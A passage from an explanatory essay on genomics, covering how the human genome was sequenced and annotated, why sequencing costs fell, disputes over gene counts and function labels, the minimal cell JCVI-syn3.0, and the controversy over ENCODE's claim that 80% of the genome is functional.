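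## The Human Genome Project: reading the sequence

Biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read the sequence of human DNA. It cost the United States about $2.7 billion, roughly a third of the lowest estimate for mapping a mouse brain. Reading another human genome now costs a few hundred dollars. The cost per genome fell about 180,000-fold between 2001 and 2022, while the cost per neuron in connectomics has fallen about 165-fold since the worm connectome. The lessons we can draw from the fall in genome costs depend on exactly what became cheaper.

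### Reading DNA in fragments

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and abbreviated A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred in a row, so laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read each fragment, and used computers to put the reads in order.

The project used a method named after the biochemist Frederick Sanger, which is based on how cells copy DNA. A technician mixes many copies of a fragment with a copying enzyme, a supply of ordinary bases, and a few altered bases that stop the copying wherever the enzyme inserts them. Each of the four types of altered base carries a different dye. This produces partial copies of every length, each with a dye that identifies its last base. A sequencing machine pulls them through a hair-thin tube, or capillary, in which shorter copies travel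 faster. A laser lights up each dye as it passes, and the order of the colours gives the order of the bases.

Assembly software then looks for reads that overlap. For example, ACGTTGCA and TTGCAGGC share the letters TTGCA, so they could combine into ACGTTGCAGGC. Real overlaps have to be much longer, because in a random sequence of 3 billion letters, a given five-letter string should turn up about 3 million times. A given 20-letter string would probably not turn up at all.

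### How many reads are enough?

Fragments come from random places, so some letters are read many times and others never. Suppose a laboratory makes *N* reads of *L* letters each from a genome of *G* letters. The average depth, or coverage, is *c* = *NL*/*G*. The chance that one read misses a particular letter is 1 − *L*/*G*, so the chance that all *N* reads miss it is (1 − *L*/*G*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−*c*</sup>. At a depth of 1, about 37% of the genome remains unread. At a depth of 8, 0.03% remains unread, or about a million letters of the human genome.

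The same reasoning gives the number of gaps. A gap follows a read if no other read begins within that read, which also has a probability of about e<sup>−*c*</sup>. With reads of 550 letters, a depth of 8 takes about 44 million reads and should leave about 15,000 gaps, averaging under 70 letters.

In practice, the gaps were far larger than this because the formula assumes that software can place every read. Much of the genome consists of repeats, which are stretches of DNA that occur in many places with little or no variation. Suppose a chromosome has the sequence A-R-B-R-C-R-D, where R is a repeat longer than any read and the other letters stand for unique stretches. The order A-R-C-R-B-R-D would produce the same short reads, so no amount of extra depth could show which order is right. If many copies of a repeat follow one another directly, the software can't count them.

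### Clone by clone, or all at once

The public project dealt with repeats by working on one small region at a time. Researchers cut the genome into pieces of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 letters and inserted them into bacteria, which copied them. They used several kinds of genetic map to locate each copied piece, or clone, on the chromosomes. They then broke each clone into small fragments and assembled its reads. Two copies of a repeat that lie millions of letters apart fall in different clones, so the software never confuses them. The disadvantage was that the maps were expensive. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that they cost many tens of millions of dollars, and probably hundreds of millions.

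Celera Genomics, a company led by Craig Venter, skipped this step. In the whole-genome shotgun method, a laboratory breaks up the entire genome at once and uses software to reassemble it. To get past repeats, Celera read both ends of each fragment. If one end lies in B and the other in C, then B and C must be neighbours, even if nobody can place the reads between them.

Celera had 300 sequencing machines that together produced 175,000 reads a day, Weitzman reported in *The Celera paper*. Over nine months they produced about 27 million reads, according to *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), the company's account of its results. These reads covered each base an average of 5.11 times, which would leave about 0.6% of the genome unread even if it had no repeated sequences.

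Celera also used the public project's freely available data. It cut the public sequence into 550-letter pieces, enough to cover the already sequenced regions 2.9 times over, and added them to its own reads. This brought the coverage of those regions to about eightfold.

The two sides announced their results together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001, but were soon arguing again. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), all leaders of the public project, questioned whether Celera's paper was a meaningful test of the shotgun method. They argued that the cut-up public data formed a "perfect tiling path", as Genome Biology (2002) reported, with far fewer gaps than random reads of the same depth would leave. By the coverage formula, random reads at a depth of 2.9 miss about 5.5% of a region, while pieces cut at regular,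 overlapping intervals from a finished stretch miss none of it. The overlaps also preserve the order that the public project had worked out.

Celera's scientists rejected the criticism in two replies, Myers, Sutton and colleagues' *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* and Adams, Sutton and colleagues' *The independence of our genome assemblies* (2003). In the second, they denied that their assembly was only a refinement of the public one.

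Later comparisons partly vindicated both sides. Celera's scientists compared an assembly made from the company's reads alone with the nearly finished public sequence, and the two agreed on order and orientation for 97% of it. But in 2004 Evan Eichler and colleagues, including two scientists who had worked on that comparison, found that the shotgun method breaks down on duplications longer than 20,000 letters whose copies are more than 98% identical. It works very well on 95% of the euchromatin, the more loosely packed DNA that contains most genes. In *Refining the genome*, Eichler told The Scientist that the method was "not that bad" for anyone who didn't care about those duplications. Most modern projects use shotgun assembly, but the standard human reference sequence descends from the public project's clones.

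### Phred and the finishers

Machines did the reading, but a machine's reads are useful only if people know how far to trust them. A program called Phred estimated this for every letter. It measured features of the coloured peaks, such as how evenly spaced they were, and looked up how often similar peaks had led to mistakes in DNA whose sequence was already known. It reported the result as a quality score:

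*Q* = −10 log<sub>10</sub> *P*

Here *P* is the probability that the letter is wrong. A score of 20 means a 1% chance of error, 30 means 0.1%, and 40 means 0.01%. Software could therefore discard the unreliable ends of reads and choose the higher-scoring letter when two reads disagreed, without human review. Repeated reading also improves accuracy quickly. If two reads each have a 1% chance of error at some position, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong there once in 10,000 times.

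People also used the scores to decide where to look. Specialists called finishers examined places where the assembly broke off or quality was low. They might order a new read from a nearby starting point, or try different chemistry on a stretch that the enzyme copied badly. They also took apart assemblies in which several copies of a repeat had collapsed into one. A gap in a sequence resembles a split error in a connectome, and a collapsed repeat resembles a merge error.

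According to NHGRI, a typical draft of the period covered about 90% of the genome at 99.9% accuracy, and a finished sequence covered more than 95% at 99.99%. The public project produced its draft in 15 months, between April 1999 and June 2000, for about $300 million worldwide. Finishing it took until 2003 and cost about another $150 million. The final error rate was below 1 in 100,000, less than a tenth of what the standard allowed.

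Finishing therefore took about a third of the combined $450 million, even though most of the letters were already in place. That share is still modest compared with proofreading's share of the mouse-brain budget. Finishers could concentrate on the doubtful places because the software had estimated how reliable everything else was, and those estimates could be tested against known DNA.

NHGRI estimates that the first genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion, including the $450 million, the mapping and some earlier sequencing. The better-known $2.7 billion is total US spending on the project, which also paid for new technology, the genomes of other species and research on bioethics. That was less than the planned $3 billion, and the project finished in about 13 years instead of 15.

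### The last 8%

The sequence declared complete in 2003 covered only the euchromatin and still had hundreds of gaps. The missing regions were mostly heterochromatin, tightly packed DNA that consists largely of repeats. Some of the hardest repeats to sequence are in the centromeres, the regions that help pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. The centromere of the X chromosome contains about 3.1 million letters of nearly identical units repeated one after another. A 550-letter read from the middle of such a region gives almost no indication of where it came from.

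Clones didn't solve this problem, because a clone could lie entirely inside a repeated region and look much like its neighbours. Bacteria also copied some repetitive stretches poorly. Spending more on the same machines would have produced more reads that nobody could place.

Two new technologies solved this problem by producing longer reads. According to the review *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, one produces reads of about 20,000 letters that are more than 99.9% accurate. The other, nanopore sequencing, produces reads of 100,000 to over a million letters at about 98% accuracy. Two copies of a repeat that are 99.5% identical differ in 100 places over 20,000 letters. A read of the first kind has fewer than 20 errors over that length, so software can tell which copy it came from. A nanopore read has about 400 errors over the same length, which can hide the differences, but it may be long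 enough to reach unique DNA on both sides of the repeat.

The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, founded in 2019 and named after the ends of chromosomes, combined the two. It also simplified the problem by using an unusual cell line. Ordinary human cells have one set of chromosomes from each parent, so two slightly different reads may come from different places in the genome or from the same place on each parent's copy. The consortium's cells came from an abnormal pregnancy and had two nearly identical copies of the father's genome, which removed most of this ambiguity.

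In 2020, *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* presented the first human chromosome read from end to end. *The complete sequence of a human genome* followed in 2022 and covered every chromosome except the Y, a total of 3.055 billion letters. It filled in the remaining 8% of the genome and added nearly 200 million letters of new sequence. About 182 million letters had no counterpart in the previous reference, and 92.4% of those were repeats, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*.

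Reading chromosomes from end to end is still not routine. A 2026 review, *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics and telomere-to-telomere genome*, describes a project that sequenced 65 people from diverse populations with long reads but completed only 39% of their chromosomes.

### From $95 million to $525

NHGRI has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since 2001. The table combines that series with the institute's estimates for the original project.

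| Date | What was produced or priced | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | The public project's draft | about $300 million |
| 2000–2003 | Finishing that draft | about $150 million |
| 2001 | One genome, production costs only | over $95 million |
| 2003 | A second reference genome (hypothetical) | about $50 million |
| 2006 | A high-quality draft | about $14 million |
| Mid-2015 | A high-quality draft | just above $4,000 |
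| Late 2015 | A high-quality draft | under $1,500 |
| 2022 | One genome, production costs only | $525 |

The 2001 and 2022 figures are the first and last in the NHGRI series, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. Our World in Data republishes NHGRI's cost data, without adjusting for inflation, in *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, and expects to update it next in December 2026. More recent prices come from manufacturers. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, claimed $200 per genome as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics. That price isn't directly comparable with NHGRI's figures, because a price can be above or below the cost, and companies differ in what they include.

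The cost of sequencing a genome fell at very different rates over time. Between 2001 and 2006, it halved a little faster than every two years, about the pace of Moore's law, the trend by which computing power doubles every two years. From 2006 to late 2015, it halved about every nine months on average. Since then it has halved about every four years. If the cost had followed Moore's law throughout, a genome in 2022 would have cost about $70,000.

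The sudden break came in January 2008, when the centres in NHGRI's cost data switched from Sanger sequencing to "second-generation" machines. The type that became most common attaches millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface, adds one dyed base to every fragment, photographs the whole surface, removes the dye and repeats the cycle. Each photograph records one letter from each of millions of fragments, whereas a capillary in a Sanger machine handles one fragment at a time.

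The new reads were much shorter, at 75 to 150 letters compared with 500 to 600. NHGRI therefore assumes that these machines read each genome 30 times over, compared with 6 times for Sanger sequencing, so sequencing a genome meant reading 18 billion letters in 2001 and 90 billion in 2022. The cost per million letters fell roughly 900,000-fold, from about $5,300 to about half a cent. Because each genome was read more times, the cost per genome fell by only about one-fifth of that factor.

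The product also changed. The figures after 2008 are for *re-sequencing*, in which software compares a person's reads with the existing reference instead of assembling the genome from the reads alone. Assembly without a reference would require greater sequencing depth. By 2015, nearly all human genomes were unfinished drafts. Laboratories mostly stopped finishing genomes because the reference let them use a draft for most purposes, so the labour of finishing didn't become 180,000 times cheaper.

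NHGRI's figures include wages, chemicals, overheads and the cost of the sequencing machines spread over three years. They leave out quality control, technology development and the management of individual projects. They also leave out most of the computing done after the machine produces its reads, including assembly, comparison with the reference and the search for variants. They don't cover interpreting those variants either, which may take an expert far longer than the sequencing. The $525 is a good measure of the cost of producing reads, but it understates the cost of understanding someone's genome.

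### Why reading became so cheap

Sequencing only reads the raw data, and reading the raw data of an artificial neural network takes almost no work. The fall in sequencing costs is therefore useful mainly as an example of the conditions in which automation works well.

The most important condition was probably that sequencing repeats one chemical operation. Adding a base to a fragment works in much the same way wherever the fragment came from, so engineers could run millions of reactions side by side without making decisions about each one. Imaging a brain is somewhat uniform in this way, but tracing it is less so, because a thick dendrite and a 15-nanometre fibre present different problems, and it takes some judgement to tell which one is present.

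Sequencing also has a known alphabet. The machine reads each position as one of four bases that chemists had identified long before the project began, and improving the machine doesn't change that list. The hemibrain team had no established list of cell types for most of its neurons, and later researchers revised many of the types it proposed.

Finally, laboratories could measure the error rate by sequencing DNA whose letters they already knew and counting the mistakes. This let them see whether a cheaper method was good enough. In practice, NHGRI notes that the second-generation machines had no single accepted measure of accuracy, so its centres relied on scores supplied by the manufacturers. But anyone who doubted a score could test it by reading the same DNA again on another machine.

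Long repeats have the same chemistry as the rest of the genome, and sequencing machines read their individual letters about as well. But laboratories couldn't check where a short read from a repeat belonged. Those regions remained unfinished for almost two decades after 2003, including the years when the cost per letter was falling fastest.

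## Genome annotation: finding genes and saying what they do

The Human Genome Project's two central goals were to work out the structure of human DNA and to find every human gene. Biologists have achieved the first, but the second has proved far more complicated than they expected, according to *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala et al., 2023). Genes are not marked off from one another in the finished sequence, so annotators have to find them before working out what each one does.

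### Statistical gene finders

A protein-coding gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA and then translates into a protein. The cell reads the RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Translation usually starts at the codon ATG and ends at one of three stop codons. Most human genes consist of several pieces, called exons, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA before translating it. A cell can often join a gene's exons in more than one way, so one gene may produce many different transcripts, or RNA copies.

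Stop codons provide a first clue to where genes are. Three of the 64 possible codons are stops, so a run of *n* codons in random DNA has a (61/64)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of containing none. For 300 codons, that is less than one in a million. Bacterial genes are usually long runs without a stop, which makes them easy to spot. But a human exon may be only 50 codons long, and 9% of random runs of that length contain no stop, so the human genome has millions of stop-free runs that arise by chance.

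Gene finders therefore combine several weak clues, often in a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats DNA as the output of a machine that switches between hidden states, such as "exon" and "outside genes", and produces letters with different frequencies in each. From the letters alone, the software calculates which series of states most probably produced them.

As an invented example, suppose that all four letters are equally common outside genes, but that 80% of the letters in exons are G or C. A ten-letter stretch in which eight letters are G or C is about seven times as likely to occur inside an exon as outside a gene. Suppose also that the machine has a 1% chance of switching state at each letter. Entering and leaving an exon is then about 10,000 times less likely than staying outside, so ten letters are not enough evidence for an exon. Fifty letters with the same proportion of Gs and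 Cs are about 15,000 times as likely to occur inside an exon, which is just enough to make an exon the likelier explanation.

Real gene finders use more clues, including the signals at the edges of introns. Almost all introns begin with GT and end with AG. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* (Zerbino, Frankish and Flicek, 2020) describes two other early approaches. One compares species, because evolution tends to preserve coding sequences. The other aligns known RNA and protein sequences with the genome to see which stretches cells use.

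### One gene, three kinds of evidence

The human gene *MYH16* shows why annotators need more than one kind of evidence. Its ancestral form had 43 exons and coded for a muscle protein, myosin heavy chain 16. All 43 exons remain in the human genome, so the gene is easy to find by comparison with other mammals. But exon 16 has lost two letters, which shifts every codon after the deletion, just as THE FAT CAT SAT becomes THE TCA TSA T without the letters FA. Annotators had long classified *MYH16* as a pseudogene, a defective copy or remnant of a gene. Some biologists thought its loss had been a key step in the shrinking of the human jaw.

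A statistical gene finder cannot settle such a case, because a disabled gene can keep the letter frequencies of a working one. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024) reports RNA evidence that human cells copy the gene almost exclusively from a new starting point between exons 19 and 20, beyond the damage. The resulting transcript contains a start codon and could produce a protein of 1,143 amino acids, with the tail of the original myosin but not its head. Researchers have also detected 36 protein fragments that match this product.

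Curators at GENCODE, which maintains a reference catalogue of human and mouse genes, therefore reclassified *MYH16* as protein-coding. They describe such decisions as judgements about the balance of probability. Nobody knows what the shortened protein does.

The gene *URAD*, by contrast, has an intact coding sequence, and cells copy it into RNA, but nobody has found the protein. Humans also lack the whole chemical pathway in which it works in other mammals. The curators still list *URAD* as coding because it might have some unknown role and it is very hard to prove that a gene has none.

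Harrow, Denoeud and colleagues (2006) describe in *GENCODE* how curators worked in the project's early years. Software first masked repetitive sequences, searched databases for matching RNA and protein sequences, and ran several gene finders. A curator then examined the results on screen, consulted the literature where necessary, and built each transcript by hand. The gene finders' predictions were only a guide, since every gene needed support from RNA or protein sequences. Laboratories then tested many of the results by looking for the predicted RNA in human tissue.

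### The EGASP contest

In 2005 a contest called EGASP measured how well software could reproduce the curators' work. It used regions chosen by ENCODE, a project to catalogue the functional parts of the genome. Fourteen groups predicted the protein-coding genes in 31 regions totalling 21.5 million letters, according to *Exogean*, a paper about one of the competing programs. The best methods predicted at least one transcript correctly for about 70% of the genes. When the organisers took all the alternative transcripts into account, the best score was 45%.

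Some of the mistakes resemble errors in connectome segmentation. One program combined exons from similar neighbouring genes, such as *HBG1* and *HBG2*, into a single long transcript, which is a kind of merge error. Programs also cut *ANKRD43* short because the available human RNA covered only part of it. Curators recovered the rest using evidence from other species. A program failed at *TRIM22* even though the database contained a complete and perfectly matching transcript.

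Software also predicted genes that probably do not exist. Harrow and colleagues took 1,215 pairs of neighbouring exons that programs had predicted outside the curated genes, and looked for the matching RNA in 24 human tissues. They confirmed only 14 pairs, two of which lay entirely outside known genes. Using the same test, they confirmed 84 of 96 pairs chosen at random from the curators' annotation. The comparison somewhat favours the curators, who already had RNA or protein evidence for their exons, but that cannot explain much of such a large gap.

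Accurate manual annotation was slow. Zerbino and colleagues report that the first manual pass over the whole human genome took about 13 years. They argue that writing software to handle every exception would have taken more effort than correcting the exceptions directly, though they thought machine learning might change this and could be trained on the manual annotations.

### How GENCODE divides the work

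GENCODE's curators used to annotate each chromosome from end to end. They now concentrate on particular kinds of gene and on difficult regions, while software handles much of the routine work. *Mouse genomic and cellular annotations* describes a single database that holds both the curators' and the software's annotations, in which curators approve, update or remove the computed ones.

The largest recent additions came from an automated pipeline called TAGENE, which builds transcripts from long RNA reads. GENCODE's staff tested and adjusted it repeatedly until its output approached the quality of manual work. It then added more than 140,000 human transcripts of long non-coding RNA, which cells do not translate into protein. This is the category whose function annotators know least about. Between April 2022 and October 2024, the number of human genes in it rose from 19,095 to 35,934, while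 the number of protein-coding genes rose by only 63.

Over the same period, GENCODE also modified close to a quarter of its existing human and mouse protein-coding genes, long non-coding RNA genes and pseudogenes in some way. Mudge and colleagues consider it impractical to annotate further human genomes by hand as they did the first. Software can instead copy most of the annotation from the reference genome, much as the fly teams copied cell types from earlier maps. People are still needed for regions where the genomes differ most, such as long duplications.

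### From 100,000 genes to fewer than 20,000

In the 1980s, biologists estimated that humans have between 50,000 and 100,000 genes. The estimate fell to between 30,000 and 40,000 when the draft sequence appeared in 2001, and GENCODE listed 19,433 protein-coding genes in October 2024. Most of the decline over GENCODE's history came from removing early computer predictions that neither experiments nor comparisons between species supported.

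The three main catalogues, GENCODE, RefSeq and UniProtKB, still differ on which human genes code for proteins. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, counted 21,871 genes that at least one of them lists as coding. All three list 19,268 of these, and only one or two list the other 2,603, almost 12%.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Of the disputed genes, 669 are "readthrough" genes, whose transcripts run from one gene into the next, and 429 are fragments that immune cells combine to make antibodies and similar proteins. The catalogues have different rules for counting both. Excluding both groups leaves about 1,500 disputed genes, roughly a third fewer than in a similar comparison published in 2018. But the curators of the three catalogues now work together, so their growing agreement is not independent confirmation.

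Genetic variation between people provides a more independent test. Some variants in a coding gene change an amino acid, while others, called silent variants, leave the protein the same. If the protein matters, natural selection stops many of the harmful changes from becoming common. In genes with good protein evidence, rare variants include 1.96 amino-acid changes for every silent one, but common variants include only 0.9. In the 681 RefSeq genes that at least one other catalogue does not accept, the ratio hardly falls, from 2.31 to 2.24. Most of those genes therefore probably don't produce a protein that matters.

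Maquedano and colleagues think that as many as 3,000 of the listed genes may not be coding genes. Some of these, including *HIGD2B*, appear in all three catalogues. *HIGD2B* arose as a copy of an important gene and has an intact coding sequence. Cells in the testis copy it into RNA, but nobody has found its protein, and the gene is no longer intact in many monkeys.

The count could also rise, because cells translate many short stretches of RNA that no catalogue lists as genes. GENCODE helped compile a list of 7,264 of these but accepted only ten as new protein-coding genes at the time. There is now preliminary evidence that the products of more than 1,000 exist, though this does not show that those products do anything.

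### Copied labels

Biologists can work out a protein's sequence from the location of its gene, but not what the protein does. Finding that out takes experiments, and laboratories sequence new genes far faster than they can study them. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) point out in *Annotation Error in Public Databases* that most protein sequences in public databases have therefore never been studied in a laboratory, and that software supplies their labels.

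The usual way to label a protein's function is to find a similar protein that is already labeled and copy its label. This often works, because similar proteins usually descend from a common ancestor and may still do the same job. But a small change in the part of an enzyme that carries out its reaction can alter or stop the reaction, even if the rest of the protein looks the same.

Software can also copy labels in chains. Suppose a laboratory establishes what protein A does. Software copies A's label to the similar protein B, and later copies B's label to C, which resembles B but is much less like A. If each step is right 90% of the time and mistakes never cancel out, a label five copies away from the experiment is right only about 59% of the time. If somebody later corrects B, the mistake remains in C unless the database recorded where C's label came from. GENCODE's curators avoided a similar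 problem in gene finding by refusing to use RefSeq entries as evidence.

Schnoes and colleagues measured how often such labels are wrong, using 2005 database entries for 37 well-studied families of enzymes. The average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups containing these families, according to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*. The usual mistake was to give a label more specific than the evidence supported. For example, the evidence might show only that a protein transfers a phosphate group to some other molecule, while its label specifies which molecule. Such a label can be more misleading than a blank because readers have no reason to check it.

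Those error rates come from families that biologists already understood well. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations* (2021) examined a class with less experimental evidence. Lab tests of 122 representative proteins found four other kinds of activity in some of them, all incompatible with their labels. Sequence comparisons suggested that at least 78% of the proteins in the class may be mislabeled. This result for one class isn't a general error rate, but it shows that a label can be wrong for most of the proteins that share it.

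Long non-coding RNA genes usually have no reliable label to copy. Amaral and colleagues note that biologists have no validated way to predict such a gene's function from its sequence. Many of these genes are named after a neighbouring protein-coding gene, which can wrongly suggest that the two have related functions.

### The unknome

Research on gene function also tends to favour genes biologists already know something about. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023, *Functional unknomics*) built the Unknome, a public database that ranks proteins by how little is known about them. They then tested whether little-known genes are neglected because they don't matter.

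The researchers chose 260 little-known genes that both flies and humans have. In fruit flies, they reduced the activity of each gene with RNA interference, in which a short piece of RNA makes cells destroy the matching transcripts. Reducing the activity of some genes killed the flies. Among the rest, the researchers found genes that affect fertility, development, movement, resistance to stress and the cell's handling of defective proteins. They confirmed some of the results by disrupting the genes directly, and showed that one of the genes is part of Notch signalling, which neighbouring cells use to communicate.

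So at least some of these genes had been neglected even though they were important. However, a screen of this kind mostly shows what goes wrong without a gene. Learning that flies need a gene to reproduce is a useful start, but it leaves open what the protein does inside the cell.

### A cell with 473 genes

The bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 raises the same problem in its simplest form, because it needs almost all of its genes to grow normally. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute began with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with a small genome. They first made syn1.0, a living cell with a synthetic copy of that genome and 901 genes, then tried to remove everything it could do without.

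Their first design, which relied on existing annotations and knowledge of which genes were essential, did not produce a living cell, according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*. The researchers then inserted pieces of DNA at random into syn1.0 to disrupt its genes and observed which cells survived. They found 240 genes that the cell could not lose and 432 that it could. Losing any of the other 229 slowed its growth by varying amounts.

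Such a list does not lead directly to a minimal genome, because two genes may do the same job. A cell can lose either one without much harm, so both look dispensable, but it dies if it loses both. The researchers had to find combinations of deletions that a cell could survive. The resulting genome, published in 2016, had 473 genes, of which 438 coded for proteins and 35 for RNA. Cells with this genome took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

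Nobody could give a specific function for 149 of these genes, nearly a third of the total. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019), 79 of the 149 did not even fit a broad category. The other 70 had general labels such as "transporter", with no indication of what they transport.

Biologists have since explained some of these genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, looked for missing functions as an engineer would, by asking what a working cell needs. Others found genes that probably remove damaged proteins or the toxic by-products of chemical mistakes. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) reported in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that the functions of about 15% of the protein-coding genes, roughly 65, were still unknown in August 2026.

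Mushegian and colleagues studied 56 proteins that earlier work had left without an informative label. They compared the proteins' sequences with known families and compared their shapes, as predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, with known structures. They found informative similarities for 16 of the 56, but these are computed predictions that laboratories still have to test. The other 40 proteins have no such prediction.

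Some of the new labels are also more informative about a protein's ancestry than its job. The gene MMSYN1_0281 is essential, and its protein resembles DarT, a bacterial toxin. But all four amino acids that DarT needs for its chemical activity are different in this protein, so it is probably not a working toxin. It is also unclear why a bacterium living alone in a rich laboratory medium would need a protein related to a toxin. Some other puzzling cases may arise because disrupting the gene damages the activity of its neighbours, but the researchers found no sign of that here.

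### Simulating the minimal cell

The minimal cell is a natural candidate for a whole-cell model, which simulates all of a cell's main processes over time, because it has so few genes. Modellers mostly use syn3A, a version with 19 genes put back, which divides in about two hours and has a more regular shape. A kinetic model of syn3A simulates the cell's chemical reactions through a cycle of growth and division. Researchers can use it to estimate how much energy each process uses and how quickly the cell copies and translates its genes.

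Other models represent the cell's physical structure. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* simulates how the whole chromosome moves and folds, using one particle for every ten letters of DNA. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a model of the entire cell from its individual molecules. A newer version in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* contains 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules, but represents a cell of only half the usual diameter. The main achievement of both whole-cell models is their construction, and neither simulates anything close to a full life cycle.

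These models can predict the behaviour of processes that biologists already understand fairly well. If a gene's function is unknown, there is no known reaction to put into the equations, so a model cannot predict why the cell dies without that gene. But a model can show that something is missing. The minimal cell has the genes to process sialic acid, a type of sugar, but biologists had not identified a protein that brings it into the cell. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that the protein encoded by the essential gene MMSYN1_0325 may do this, because it resembles known sugar transporters. It also resembles proteins that transport the building blocks of DNA and RNA, for which the cell has no identified transporter either. Only an experiment can show which it transports, if either.

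## ENCODE and genetic variants: what counts as a function

The protein-coding parts of genes make up little more than 1% of human DNA. Some of the rest controls when cells use those genes, which is how a liver cell and a nerve cell can differ although they carry the same DNA. When biologists finished sequencing the genome, they did not know how much of it controls genes, or where most of those controlling regions are. ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, set out in 2003 to find every functional part of the genome. In 2012 the project announced that it had assigned functions to 80% of the genome, and many biologists objected that its experiments had not tested for function.

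### What ENCODE measured

*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) analysed 1,640 data sets from 147 cell types. The consortium tested for four main kinds of activity.

The researchers sequenced RNA and matched it to the genome to find the DNA that cells copy into RNA. They found open DNA using an enzyme, DNase I, that cuts DNA most easily where other molecules can reach it. They also mapped where transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes up or down, attach to DNA. Finally, they mapped chemical tags on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Some of these tags are common near active genes and others near silent ones.

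The consortium defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that either encodes a product, such as a protein, or shows a reproducible biochemical signature. A letter of DNA therefore counted as functional if it lay in a region that gave a signal in at least one kind of experiment on at least one type of cell, and the total grew with every cell type added. In the best-studied types, open DNA covered an average of 1.0% of the genome in each type and 3.9% when those types were combined. Across all the types tested, it covered 15.2%.

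RNA covered 62% of the genome, more than any other signal. Much of this came from introns, which cells later cut out of the RNA. Histone tags covered 56.1%, and all the signals together covered 80.4%. The strictest test required evidence that a regulatory protein touches the specific DNA letters being counted, and 8.5% of the genome met it.

Ewan Birney, who led the analysis, explained the choice of figure on the day of publication in *encode my own thoughts* (Birney 2012). He wrote that he had first wanted to give two numbers, 80% overall and a "conservative floor" of 20%. The 20% came from adding exons to the strict figure, which gives 9%, and then allowing for the elements ENCODE had missed, probably at least half of them. The team decided that two very different numbers would take too much explaining. It chose 80% partly to include every experiment and partly because the larger number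 "brings home the impact of this work to a much wider audience".

### The objections of Graur and Doolittle

The best-known attack, *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur, Zheng and colleagues, 2013), began with evolution. Natural selection removes many harmful mutations, so useful DNA changes more slowly over generations than DNA in which mutations make no difference. By comparing species, biologists had estimated that less than 10% of the human genome shows this sign of selection. If 80% is functional, then at least 70% must have a function that no mutation can damage, which Graur and colleagues considered absurd.

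They also accused the consortium of a logical error. DNA that controls genes is usually open, but that does not mean open DNA usually controls genes. Such false positives are likely because a transcription factor typically recognises only 6 to 15 letters. A given eight-letter string would occur about 46,000 times by chance in a random sequence of 3 billion letters. A protein that attaches to some of those sites would produce a reproducible signal there, whether or not the binding had a function.

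The third objection concerned the meaning of "function". Philosophers distinguish a part's selected effect, the reason evolution preserved it, from its causal role, which is whatever it contributes to some ability of the larger system. The heart's selected effect is to pump blood. The sound it makes has no selected effect, but it does have a causal role in a doctor's diagnosis. Graur and colleagues held that biologists normally mean selected effects, and that ENCODE had used the looser causal-role sense and applied it inconsistently.

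Even the looser idea of function, a causal role, requires more evidence than most of ENCODE's experiments could provide. If a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and promptly destroys the RNA, that activity may contribute nothing to anything else the cell does. To establish a causal role, researchers have to alter the stretch and see what changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy* notes that some ENCODE researchers did this for particular sites, but most of the project's experiments measured only a proxy for function.

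Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk*, approached the question through genome size, which has little to do with how complex an organism seems. Lungfish have about 30 times as much DNA as people, according to Science News' *Reports of junk DNA’s ‘demise’ were based on junky logic*. Doolittle imagined repeating ENCODE's experiments on a much larger genome, such as the lungfish's. If this turned up about as many functional elements as in humans, most of the extra DNA would be junk, or would at least have a different kind of role. If it turned up many more, lungfish might be far more complex than we are, but more likely the experiments count many sites that do nothing for the organism.

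Among ENCODE's defenders, Mattick and Dinger (2013) argued in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* that evolutionary estimates are circular, because biologists judge how slowly a sequence changes by comparing it with the remains of mobile DNA, which they assume to be useless. Mattick and Dinger added that sequences controlling genes can change more freely than protein-coding ones, and that some large genomes result from the duplication of whole sets of chromosomes. These are good reasons to treat the evolutionary figure as a minimum, but they are not evidence that 80% of the genome is functional.

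Birney had already conceded part of the critics' case. He accepted that some biochemical events are reproducible and specific to one cell type, yet make no difference to natural selection. He preferred to call these events "biologically neutral" rather than noise.

### The reply of 2014

Members of the consortium replied in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014). They called ENCODE's maps "far more important than any interim estimate" of the functional share of the genome, and did not defend 80% as that share. They distinguished three kinds of evidence, each of which can miss real functions.

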